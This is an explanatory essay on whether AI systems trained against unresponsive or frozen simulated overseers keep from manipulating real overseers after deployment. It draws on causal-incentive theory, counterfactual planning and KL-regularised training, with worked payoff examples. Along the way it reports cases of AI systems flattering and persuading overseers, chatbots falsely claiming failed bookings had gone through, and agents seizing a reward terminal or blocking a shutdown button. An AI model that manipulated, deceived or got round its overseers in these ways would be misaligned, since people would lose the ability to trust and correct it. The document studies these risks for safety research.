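# Training AI on modelled overseers and deploying it among real ones: does learned non-manipulation last?

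## Training with modelled people and deploying among real ones

Developers can train an AI system on models of people before deploying it among real ones. The system interacts repeatedly with a simulated user, customer or supervisor, and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. AI safety researchers have proposed a version of this procedure to protect against manipulation, in which nothing the system says can sway the modelled people. Trying to sway them then brings no reward, so training should not teach the system to try. But real people can be swayed, and it is not obvious that a system trained this way will refrain from manipulating them.

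The *policy* of an AI system is its rule for choosing what to say or do, given what it has observed. In a chatbot built on a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text), this rule is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts and receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can work even if the policy contains no representation of the reward. An *overseer* is a person whose job is to guide or correct the AI through judgement, approval or instructions, such as a manager who signs off an agent's plans or a rater who marks its answers good or bad.

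### Why approval is a risky reward

For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for doing well, so developers use human approval as the score. In the common method, summarised in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers train a preference model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Newer methods add much synthetic data, but human feedback remains central. This feedback is a proxy for what developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), for example, describes user ratings as proxies for helpful conversation.

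A system can win approval by doing the work better or by influencing the person who gives it, which makes approval a flawed proxy. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that a person has to see the system's behaviour before evaluating it, so the behaviour can also change the evaluator. Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, gives an example in a talk (Dragan, 2024, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*). A user asks an assistant to reserve a table at a restaurant that turns out to be full. Instead of saying so, the assistant talks the user into wanting to eat somewhere else, books a table there, and gets a thumbs-up.

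*Manipulation* here means influencing a person's beliefs, preferences or judgement, as a means to the policy's end, in a way that bypasses or subverts their reasoning. If the assistant had said that the restaurant was full and named another with a similar menu, the user might still have changed plans, but nobody would call that manipulation. The word has no agreed definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort existing definitions by whether they involve incentives, intent, covertness or harm, and find difficulties with each.

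Of those four, incentive needs the most care, because it is easy to mistake for a motive. An *incentive* is a property of a training objective and its environment, not of the trained system. It exists when influencing a given variable, such as the overseer's mood, would better achieve the objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may never act on an incentive, because it had too little data, training or capacity. They also note that a system can manipulate without an incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative passages in its human-written training text.

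Some evidence suggests that the incentive created by approval is real. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up at rates above the baseline. This is a correlation, and some of it may reflect people who like to defer. Still, a developer who trained on those ratings would, on average, reward some conversations with this potential. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, see a general pressure of this kind in any training that rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators'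 preferences.

### The remedy and its two forms

One remedy is to stop the policy's effects on people from changing its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts shape a reader's opinions, and opinions shape clicks, so the system might raise its reward by stirring up strong emotions that make clicks easier to predict. In the redesigned version, the system is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model of the reader's preferences predicts. The real reader may still drift towards outrage, but the model does not change with them, so the drift adds nothing to the reward. The system can still increase its reward as its designers intended, by finding posts that suit the modelled reader.

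Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the model must predict what the *original* reader would click, meaning the reader as they were before any posts influenced them. If the model learned from readers already influenced by earlier posts, its predictions will reflect that influence. The researchers suggest fitting the model to the clicks each post would get if the reader saw it alone.

An ordinary preference model can fail a similar test, because it learned from the verdicts of people whom flattery may have pleased. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred, on synthetic prompts, the reply with more potential to distort the user's beliefs or choices. A policy that trains against such a model can still be rewarded for flattery, even if the model's parameters stay fixed and no human is present.

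So "a fixed model of people" can mean two things, and they differ on exactly the point at issue.

An *unresponsive model* is a model of people in which their beliefs and judgements follow a set course whatever the policy does. A modelled overseer may grow stricter over a month, as long as nothing the policy does makes them stricter. The overseer can also judge proposals differently, since a good one can fit their standards better than a bad one, but the policy cannot change those standards. Persuasion therefore has no effect, and if it has any downside, the policy does better without it.

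A *frozen simulator* is a simulated person who reacts to what the policy says but whose parameters do not change during the policy's training. If a language model playing a customer tends to turn warm when complimented, it will keep that tendency throughout training, and a policy rewarded for the customer's warmth can learn to compliment the customer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots for the approval of users played by an off-the-shelf language model. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the chatbots learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to discourage the user from taking the trip.

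*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the remedy to objectives that ignore any effect running through a protected part of a person's state. The field's terminology is confusing here, because the paper calls the 2021 device a "frozen preference model", but the device is unresponsive by the definitions above.

The safety argument concerns models of people that do not respond to the agent, but current practice mostly uses simulators that react, even if the simulators are frozen. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant type as a language model prompted to role-play a user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports the same move towards simulated users in reinforcement learning for agents that hold long conversations. *Bridging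 the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists eight methods for training agents through user simulation or its extensions, of which only OpenClaw-RL learns from live users. Simulators that react are preferable because a system cannot learn to ask useful questions from a partner whose answers ignore them. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes user simulators of this kind, which generate each response from the agent's actions and the dialogue so far.

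A simulator could in principle answer questions freely while its judgement of the agent's work followed a preset course, and that would be enough for the safety argument. But the simulator has to be designed that way. We can't tell whether manipulation was rewarded just from knowing that a system was trained against a fixed user model.

### What changes at deployment

Carroll and colleagues describe the unresponsive approach as *hiding* an incentive rather than removing it. The designer optimises the system using a deliberately false causal model, in which the system's outputs do not affect some part of the person's state. To remove the incentive, the designer would have to change the facts, for example by giving the system no actions that affect people. Once deployed, the system interacts with real people, and its outputs can affect the part of their state that the model treated as unaffected.

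Real overseers react to what a system tells them, so a well-aimed appeal may lead one to approve something they would otherwise have sent back. They also remember, which lets influence build up over time. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender cannot addict anyone in one step, but it might over many steps. Memory also works against the system, since an overseer can remember a trick.

Real people differ from one another and from the simulated people that developers now use. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators, all playing the customer in a set of 165 airline and retail service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform. They gave all their information up front, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach without objecting, whereas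 people pushed back. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to human users, while separate groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The participants were paid crowd workers playing a role, so the human data also involved some acting. People also vary in how susceptible they are. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300.

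People also learn about the system. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and later regretted it, recognising that the words were not their own. Overseers can read logs and talk to colleagues. An overseer changes over a year of working with an agent, and an unresponsive model cannot represent any changes that the agent's own conduct caused.

Dragan argues that the danger from a badly chosen goal depends on such differences between training and use. A longer horizon, an unfamiliar state or new information can change which action best serves the goal, and a system that can pursue its goal coherently in new situations might then take that action. Whether a policy trained on an unresponsive model can pursue a goal that coherently is a separate question.

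### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent drafts proposals for an overseer and receives 1 for each approval and 0 for each refusal. The overseer approves an ordinary draft with probability 0.60. The agent can also add a persuasive passage that plays on the overseer's tiredness or vanity and contains no information about the proposal's merits. The agent's expected payoff is the probability of approval, minus 0.05 for the added time and length if it includes the passage.

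| | Approval if the agent persuades | Payoff from persuading | Payoff from not persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive model | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Real overseer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

In the unresponsive model, the passage has no effect on approval, so including it incurs a 0.05 penalty and lowers the agent's reward from 0.60 to 0.55. Reinforcement learning will therefore tend to remove the passage. Without the penalty, both choices would earn 0.60 and training would favour neither. With a real overseer whose approval rises to 0.90, persuading earns 0.85, compared with 0.60 for not persuading. In general, persuading increases the reward whenever it raises approval by more than the penalty, which in this case means to anything above 0.65.

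A frozen simulator could fall on either side of that line. If flattery moves the simulated overseer from 0.60 to 0.75, persuading yields 0.70 and training will favour it. If flattery moves the overseer only to 0.62, persuading yields 0.57 and training will tend to remove it, much as training with the unresponsive model does. But nobody designed the simulator to resist flattery, and a policy that tries enough phrasings may find one that works.

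The example assumes that persuasion raises every overseer's approval probability to 0.90, but real overseers need not all be so easily persuaded. Suppose a fraction *f* of them rise to 0.90 and the rest stay at 0.60. Persuading everyone then yields 0.55 + 0.30*f*, which beats 0.60 once *f* exceeds one in six. An agent that could identify the persuadable overseers would gain from persuading them, however few there were. Discovery could erase that gain. If an overseer who notices the trick approves later proposals with probability 0.40 instead of 0.60, the agent loses 0.20 on each one, and two such proposals more than cancel the 0.25 it gained. The example leaves out these complications to focus on the case where manipulation would benefit the agent after deployment, because only then does the agent have an incentive to abandon its restraint.

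### The question

Will a policy that learned not to persuade in the first world persuade in the second, with no further training?

"No further training" means that the weights stay as they were on the day of deployment. If the developer kept training the policy on real approvals, the 0.85 would become a training reward for persuading, and the incentive would return in full. With the weights fixed, the 0.85 can affect the policy's conduct only if something in the policy already responds to facts about what persuading would earn. The policy's conduct can still change in response to new information, since its current input and any stored memory may contain a record of how this overseer has behaved.

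*Restraint* is the absence of manipulation in a trained policy's behaviour, whatever its cause. If training on the unresponsive model goes well, it produces restraint in the first world. The payoffs explain why this happens, but not what the policy learned. One policy might omit the persuasive passage out of habit, in any circumstances. Another might omit it because it never worked on the people the policy trained on. Both would score 0.60 throughout training, so a developer could not tell them apart by their reward.

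## What the training removes, and what the proof covers

Farquhar and colleagues provide the strongest formal support for training on an unresponsive model. They prove that a policy that is optimal for a suitably altered objective has no incentive to use a protected part of a person's state as a means to reward. But the theorem covers optimal policies in an altered model of the world, not the trained network that a developer deploys in the real one.

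### Delicate state

A designer who fears that an agent will shift its users' political views could penalise bad shifts, but would then have to decide which views are bad. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment *subtle* if, like political views, it is hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable* if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A part with both properties is *delicate*.

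They give several reasons why a state may be subtle. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, or designers may not trust themselves to write one down. The law may forbid a reward that depends on it, as with the market price of an asset. A good reward may also be unenforceable, because an agent that tampers with the mechanism computing its reward may also disable the penalty for tampering. Whenever approval is the reward, an overseer's judgement has this last problem, because an overseer whom the agent has won over may no longer object to it.

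Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the agent's incentive to influence a delicate state, rather than trying to rank the values that state can take. This differs from penalising change. Ward and colleagues point out that an agent penalised for changing a user's preferences gains by holding them in place, so it might keep the user from developing new interests. Under the proposal, the agent gains nothing by changing the preferences or by holding them in place.

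### Finding an incentive on a diagram

The proof uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which nodes stand for variables and an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Some nodes are the agent's decisions, some are its rewards (called utilities), and the rest describe the world. For an agent that drafts proposals, one chain of arrows might run from the draft to approval through the proposal's merits, and another through the overseer's mood.

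An *instrumental control incentive* is the formal version of an incentive to influence something. To check for one on a variable X, we keep an optimal policy's action fixed but give X the value it would have had if the agent had acted differently. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some such substitution changes the expected total reward. In the drafting example, we would keep the flattering draft but give the overseer the mood that a plain draft would have produced. If expected approval falls, the flattery was increasing reward through its effect on the overseer's mood.

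*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gave an early version of a test that needs only the diagram. A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward. Without such a chain, there is no incentive, whatever numbers are attached to the diagram. There may also be no incentive when the chain exists, because the numbers might make the effect zero.

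The test covers only influence used as a means. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a separate term, *impact incentive*, for a tendency to influence a variable either as a means or as a side effect. An agent can have no instrumental control incentive on an overseer's mood and still regularly change that mood as a side effect.

*MONA* (2025) applies the test for control incentives to a training method that optimises each action for its immediate results plus an approval score. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas the MONA agent has one only on the current state and current rewards, which include the approval score. The method therefore removes the incentive to influence an overseer now for the sake of later rewards, but not the incentive to influence the current approval score.

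### Cutting the paths

Farquhar and colleagues split the world at each time step into a delicate part and a *robust* part, which the agent may use freely. In the original diagram, the agent's action can change both parts, and each part can change the other at the next step. Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows into the delicate part from both the agent's action and the robust part, because otherwise the agent could still influence the overseer's mood indirectly, for example by arranging a pleasant office. The delicate part keeps its outgoing arrows, so an overseer's mood still affects what they approve.

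The *path-specific objective* scores an action by the return it would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have under some default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate this "natural" development.

| Method | How the delicate state develops in the calculation | Example for an overseer's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | As it would under a trusted alternative policy | As if a plain template had written every draft |
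| State baseline | By a rule that predicts its usual course | A little stricter each month |
| Fixed state | It stays at its current value | Whatever they are today |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a simulation good enough to work out what the alternative policy would have caused. The other two are heuristics. In all three, the filled-in value must not depend on the action under evaluation, or the incentive returns. All three therefore give an unresponsive model in the sense defined earlier. If the filled-in value were instead the one that the agent's own behaviour would produce, the result would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

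Several earlier proposals are versions of this idea. The frozen preference model uses a fixed state. In *decoupled approval*, the agent receives a reward for a different action from the one it took, so an action that corrupts the approval process does not receive the corrupted score. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as a policy baseline in which the alternative policy is the agent's own, sampled a second time. *Context swapping* moves a population of recommender systems to different groups of users at each step, so a system that changes its users' tastes moves on before it can benefit. The systems return to the same users after a fixed number of steps, however, so swapping weakens the incentive to change tastes but does not remove it.

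### Why the calculation needs a simulator

Beyond a single time step, experiments generally cannot measure the effect that a path-specific objective is based on. Suppose a good draft makes a project succeed, which brings later rewards and also pleases the overseer. The draft's score should include only the first effect. To calculate it, we would need the project to succeed when determining the rewards, but to go as it would have gone with the default draft when determining the overseer's mood. No real project can do both, and trying each draft on a different occasion doesn't solve the problem, because the luck that shaped one project will not repeat itself in the other.

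A simulator can avoid this problem because its designer can run the same episode twice with the same random draws, once for each draft, and copy the overseer's mood from one run into the other. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues note that the effect can be computed under extra independence assumptions, which a designer can justify in a simulated environment. The result then describes the simulated people, so the score will be wrong if the simulation is poor. The incentive still disappears, because removing it requires only that the filled-in value not depend on the action.

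A developer who estimates the effect from records of real people faces a further difficulty. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, describe a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to get them to spend more. A newcomer loses to someone with a flashy, expensive mace, comes to overrate the mace, and buys one. To prevent this, the designer tells the algorithm to predict purchases from how the newcomer ranked the weapons before the match. But the match also taught the newcomer how to use a mace, and the designer did not protect that knowledge.

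In the game's records, learning to use the mace and coming to overrate it always occur together. A learned predictor can therefore attribute the purchase to the knowledge alone, and still predict a sale when the original ranking is filled in. The algorithm then keeps choosing the opponent with the mace, as it did before its objective was changed, and the records contain no cases that would correct the predictor.

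In a comment under the post, researchers who worked on the incentive test agreed that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced. The reply was that the problem is worse than side effects, because the algorithm can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the protected variable. I think this objection succeeds against objectives that protect one part of a person while the rest is learned from data.

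A model avoids this if nothing the agent does can change any part of the overseer's judgement. But then the modelled overseer also cannot learn anything from a good explanation.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small world in which an agent has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long route is always open, but the ice-cream melts before the agent arrives. The short route is quick, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The delicate state is the person's position, which the agent can change by pushing them into the river.

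| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Push the person | Person moves to the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its actions as if the person will stay where they are now. With the person on the path, the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues also score both agents on a measure that deducts 11 for pushing, to represent what the designers really care about. The ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1. The designers could have put the deduction into the reward in a case this simple, but the method is for cases where they don't know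 how to.

The path-specific agent does take the short way if the person is already in the river, because the calculation then fixes the person's position there and the short way earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues test this by giving the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident. Its average reward rises to 1.43, and its average on the measure with the deduction falls to 0.9. An agent that refused the short way after an accident would score lower still on that measure, since the harm has already happened.

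An overseer can also be swayed by accident. Suppose a draft mentions a town because the project is there, and the overseer, who grew up in that town, warms to the agent. The agent had no incentive to cause this. But if it can observe the overseer's mood, and its objective holds that mood at its current value, its best move may be to submit a doubtful proposal it would otherwise have held back.

A policy can learn from this training that a well-disposed overseer is more valuable than a strict one, but it gets no credit for making an overseer well disposed. If it later learned how its own words affect an overseer, it would have both pieces of knowledge it needs to manipulate one.

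### Influence without an incentive

The larger experiment uses a simulated recommender system from earlier work on context swapping. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and small neural networks choose which articles to show. Users click more often on the types of article they prefer. When a user clicks, users of the same type visit more often, and seeing a type of article makes users like that type slightly more. The networks learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps the best-scoring networks replace the worst.

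Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they considered it acceptable for a recommender to earn repeat visits by giving good recommendations. They changed the score used to select which networks survive, computing it as if users' preferences had developed naturally. For the policy baseline, they computed it as if those preferences had developed under a recommender that chose at random.

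Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked good early on because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the networks more accurate and produced more drift.

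The simulated users' preferences still drifted under every method. They drifted somewhat even when a recommender chose articles at random, because the users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows the same topics to the same people more often, so it changes their preferences faster, whether or not it has an incentive to change them.

This is why Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, *stability*. A state is stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, and the simulated users' preferences were not stable. One example can show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that one is stable.

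They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already form them under competing pressures. They also say this could fail if the content a user finds most interesting is also the content that radicalises them. An overseer's judgement could fail similarly. An agent might write fluent, confident proposals simply because such proposals score well on their merits, and an overseer who reads hundreds of them might stop checking.

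Good oversight also requires the overseer to know what is going on. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) studies agents that might receive an instruction to shut down. It examines *causal indifference*, a special case of the path-specific objective in which the agent prepares for the instruction but gains nothing by influencing whether it comes. Such an agent has no incentive either to mislead the human or to inform them. To prove that the agent is safe, Carey and Everitt have to assume that it will leave the human *vigilant*, meaning that the human asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. This assumption, which they call a bridging assumption, does not follow from the diagram.

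### From the theorem to a trained policy

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the diagram with the deleted arrows allows no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. A policy that is optimal for the path-specific objective is also optimal in the model with that diagram, so in that model it has no incentive to use the delicate state as a means to an end. This does not establish that a deployed policy will not manipulate, for three reasons.

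A policy can do something that it has no incentive to do. In the river example, the push has no effect in the altered model, so pushing the person and then taking the long way earns 1, the same as taking the long way without pushing. Unless delay reduces the total reward, a policy that starts with a push is also optimal. In the real river world, that policy would then find the person in the water and could take the short way for 10. The theorem still holds for this policy, so the designer has to make sure that something else rules it out, such as a discount on later rewards.

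Training may also fail to find an optimal policy. Rare faults barely affect the average reward, so training may leave them in place. With the penalty of 0.05 from the drafting example, a policy that persuaded in one draft out of fifty would lose only 0.001 in average reward. If it persuaded only one unusual kind of overseer, training might rarely include such an overseer.

The proof does not settle how the policy behaves where the deleted arrows exist. A policy with fixed weights responds to a familiar input as it did in training, so restraint should persist wherever deployment looks like training. But real overseers can react in ways that an unresponsive overseer model never does. One might write back that the agent's last message had changed their mind about which risks are acceptable. The theorem does not determine how an optimal policy would respond to that message.

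A developer can narrow this gap by letting simulated users react to the policy while leaving their changed preferences out of the score, as in the recommender experiment. The policy then encounters people it has swayed and gets no credit for swaying them. This prepares it for deployment better than training on people who never change, but it requires a simulator whose users react much as real people do.

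### Planning inside the restricted model

A developer could build a system that consults the altered model before every action, instead of using the model only for training. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, calls this *counterfactual planning*. The agent learns to predict the real world from its observations and uses those predictions to construct a *planning world*, in which the designer has changed some of the causal arrows. It then works out the best action in the planning world, performs it in the real world, and repeats the process at the next step.

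Holtman gives an example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post. A recommender chooses a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves the site the first time they decline to click. They click on a post about cats with probability 0.5. They click on a first post about pandas with probability only 0.4, but if they do, their opinion of pandas changes and they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts yield 2 clicks on average and five cat posts yield about 0.97, so an ordinary planner shows pandas. A planner that holds the user's opinion at its original value calculates only about 0.66 clicks for the pandas, so it shows cats.

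The restricted planner's predictive model contains the fact that panda posts hook people, but the calculation that selects posts leaves it out. Even if the planner learned much more about its users after deployment, the calculation would still leave out the planner's effect on their opinions. A trained policy has no such safeguard, because its developer used the restriction to compute rewards and deploys only the resulting weights.

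Holtman notes that one could in theory train a reinforcement learner to reproduce a counterfactual planner's actions by rewarding it for each match, though the training might take impractically long. The copy would again be a trained policy, so its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs would be uncertain.

In Holtman's main example, people oversee an agent by using a terminal to correct its reward function while it runs. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can seize the terminal and enter a new function that gives a reward of 10 to the power of 10,000. An ordinary planner tries to seize the terminal even if it has only a small chance of succeeding. In Holtman's planning world, the function currently in the terminal determines all future rewards, so the agent gains nothing by seizing the terminal and makes paperclips instead.

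The edit leaves other incentives in place. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it still has a reason to take the terminal's metal, which it could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of scrap. In a related design with a stop button, the agent has no direct reason to protect itself from the button. But it might plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and it could predict that threats would work better if it first blocked access to the button. Holtman concludes that no technique reduces the risk to zero and recommends several independent safeguards.

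*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, proposes a broader restriction called "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT). Before each decision, the agent cuts the last link in every causal path from its action to a decision by any other agent, including its own future self. It replaces those links with a fixed prior expectation of what those agents will do. The cuts apply only while it is deciding, so it can still learn an accurate model of how people respond to it.

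The restriction greatly limits what an LCDT agent can do. The agent cannot usefully ask someone to open a door, because it calculates that the request will have no effect. If a human supplies its reward, it rates all its actions as equally good. The post acknowledges these limits and proposes using such agents mainly to simulate other systems.

Commenters raised further problems. One imagined an LCDT agent burning a person's kite. The agent's model would have to combine near-certainty that the kite is gone with a high probability that the person is still flying it. Holtman replied that the model would still produce a score, but agreed that the score might be strange. Another objection was that an agent that cannot influence which button a person presses can still rewire the buttons. And because the agent ignores its effects on people's choices, it might accept terrible side effects on them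 for a tiny gain elsewhere.

The defence was that LCDT is meant to prevent deception, not to ensure good behaviour in general. An agent that sees no way to influence its overseers has no reason to hide what it is doing from them, so if it would misbehave in deployment, it should also misbehave in training, where developers could correct it. This answers the worry about concealment only if developers notice the rewired buttons.

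The defence also works only if the agent's model labels people as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of unlabelled mechanical parts, LCDT makes no cuts and gives no protection. Holtman's edits likewise require a designer to identify the variables that need protection. A language model's weights have no such labels, so a developer who wanted this kind of protection for a chatbot would have to build the planner and its model of people around the network.

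## Four things a policy may have learned when it does not manipulate

An agent that submits only plain drafts to its overseer may do so for any of four reasons. It may *lack the skill* to write a passage that would sway anyone. It may be *indifferent*, able to write such a passage and with no preference for or against manipulation itself, but persuading has not earned it more reward. It may be *averse* to manipulation itself, so that it would give up some reward to avoid manipulating. Or its restraint may be *tied to familiar listeners*, so that it leaves such passages out only when the overseer resembles those it met in training. A real policy can combine these.

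All four produce the same drafts in training, but they lead to different behaviour when the situation changes. This could happen if a real overseer visibly warms to something in an ordinary draft, if the extra length needed for persuasion no longer has a downside, or if the operator's instructions openly list a persuasive passage among the things the agent may add.

| Cause of restraint | A real overseer responds | Persuasion is free | Persuasion is an open option |
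|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | No effective manipulation, at least at first | Clumsy attempts at most | May accept if the option supplies the skill, such as a ready-made passage |
| Indifference | Persuades if it can register that persuading now pays | Persuades as often as its old habits lead it to | Accepts if that pays or fits its habits |
| Aversion | Refrains, unless the gain outweighs the aversion | Refrains | Declines, even at some cost |
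| Tied to familiar listeners | May start persuading, because the response marks the overseer as unfamiliar | Refrains with familiar listeners only | Depends on the listener more than on the offer |

A single test rarely identifies the cause. If an agent starts persuading a real overseer, it may have been indifferent to whether it persuades, or it may have learned restraint only towards simulated overseers. A developer could tell these apart by putting the agent back with its simulated training overseer and telling it that persuasive passages now earn a bonus. An indifferent agent that can act on this information should start adding them, while an agent that learned restraint towards simulated overseers should not.

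Lack of skill is the easiest cause to check, and for current language models it is the least likely. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued one side of public-policy questions with people in Britain, the United States and India. When its instructions told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When the instructions gave it a covert goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive, the figure was 8.8%. So the model could use these tactics but did so less often when it wasn't told to. We can't tell from this experiment which of the other three causes held it back, because ordering a model to manipulate pushes it much harder than offering it the chance. The listener also seems to matter, because the model used these tactics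 more often in both conditions when simulated people replaced the participants.

### Why an unresponsive model teaches indifference at most

In the drafting example, training on an unresponsive overseer discourages the persuasive passage only through its 0.05 penalty. Without that penalty, there would be no systematic pressure on the passage. The reward doesn't single out manipulation, since a paragraph of the same length about the weather would incur the same penalty.

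To teach aversion, a developer would need training cases in which manipulation works but lowers the agent's score. Training with an unresponsive overseer provides no such cases. Everitt and colleagues describe the expected result: an agent trained on predicted clicks would view changes to users' opinions as irrelevant to its performance. An averse agent would treat those changes as a reason not to act.

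The same distinction appears in older work on making agents indifferent to particular events. In Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, a robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults and later serves drinks to people wearing them. Its reward for serving drinks depends on the wristbands, so it gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. The fix is to make that reward depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot then gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. Although it has acquired no objection to giving them to teenagers, a 1% chance of a human check, with a penalty for each mistake, is now enough to make it hand them out according to its best guess of each customer's age.

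"At most" applies only to what a policy can learn from the reward. The policy might still be averse to manipulation for another reason, most plausibly because it was averse before this training began.

### The calculation

Developers usually start reinforcement learning from a *base model*, a network that has already learned from large amounts of text, and they often penalise the policy for moving away from it. The usual penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities for its possible outputs differ from the base model's. Training then tries to maximise

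expected reward − β × KL divergence from the base model.

This objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Setting the derivative for each output to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to one, shows that the logarithm of the new probability equals the logarithm of the old one plus reward/β plus a constant. Hence

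new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

The constant cancels when we compare two outputs, so their new odds are their old odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). Two outputs with equal reward therefore keep the odds they had in the base model, whatever the value of β, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

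Suppose the base model adds a persuasive passage to 20% of its drafts, perhaps because its training text contained a lot of salesmanship. The odds that a draft contains such a passage are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If adding the passage does not change the reward, training multiplies those odds by exp(0) = 1, and the trained policy still adds one to 20% of its drafts.

If the passage lowers the reward by 0.05 and β is 0.1, the multiplier is exp(−0.5), about 0.61. The odds fall to 0.15 and the rate to about 13%. If β is 0.01, the multiplier is exp(−5), about 0.0067, and the rate falls to about 0.2%. The last row of the table shows the result of training the same base model on real overseers, where persuasion raises the reward by 0.25.

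| Effect of persuading on reward | Rate with β = 0.1 | Rate with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Costs 0.05 | 13% | 0.2% |
| Gains 0.25 | 75% | Almost 100% |

A policy that persuades in one draft out of 600 would look well behaved in most tests. But the formula contains no term for manipulation, only for reward, and the rate falls from 20% to 0.2% entirely because persuading takes some extra text, which lowers the reward.

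A low β also makes the result very sensitive to small differences in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, at which a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10 to the power of 43. At that setting, a trivial difference in reward can all but eliminate persuasion or make it nearly universal, depending on which behaviour it favours. A developer who sees strong restraint in training therefore learns little about how much it would take to reverse it.

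### How well real training follows the formula

The formula describes a perfect solution, which real training only approximates. There is some evidence that habits survive. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. It found that when many policies would solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs tends to reach one close to the base model. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), small maze-running agents learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and were then trained on a different one. They still favoured features of the first object, even features that the second did not share. These agents are far simpler than a language model, but they learned their first goal through reward,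 so they are at least an example of a preference outlasting the training that produced it.

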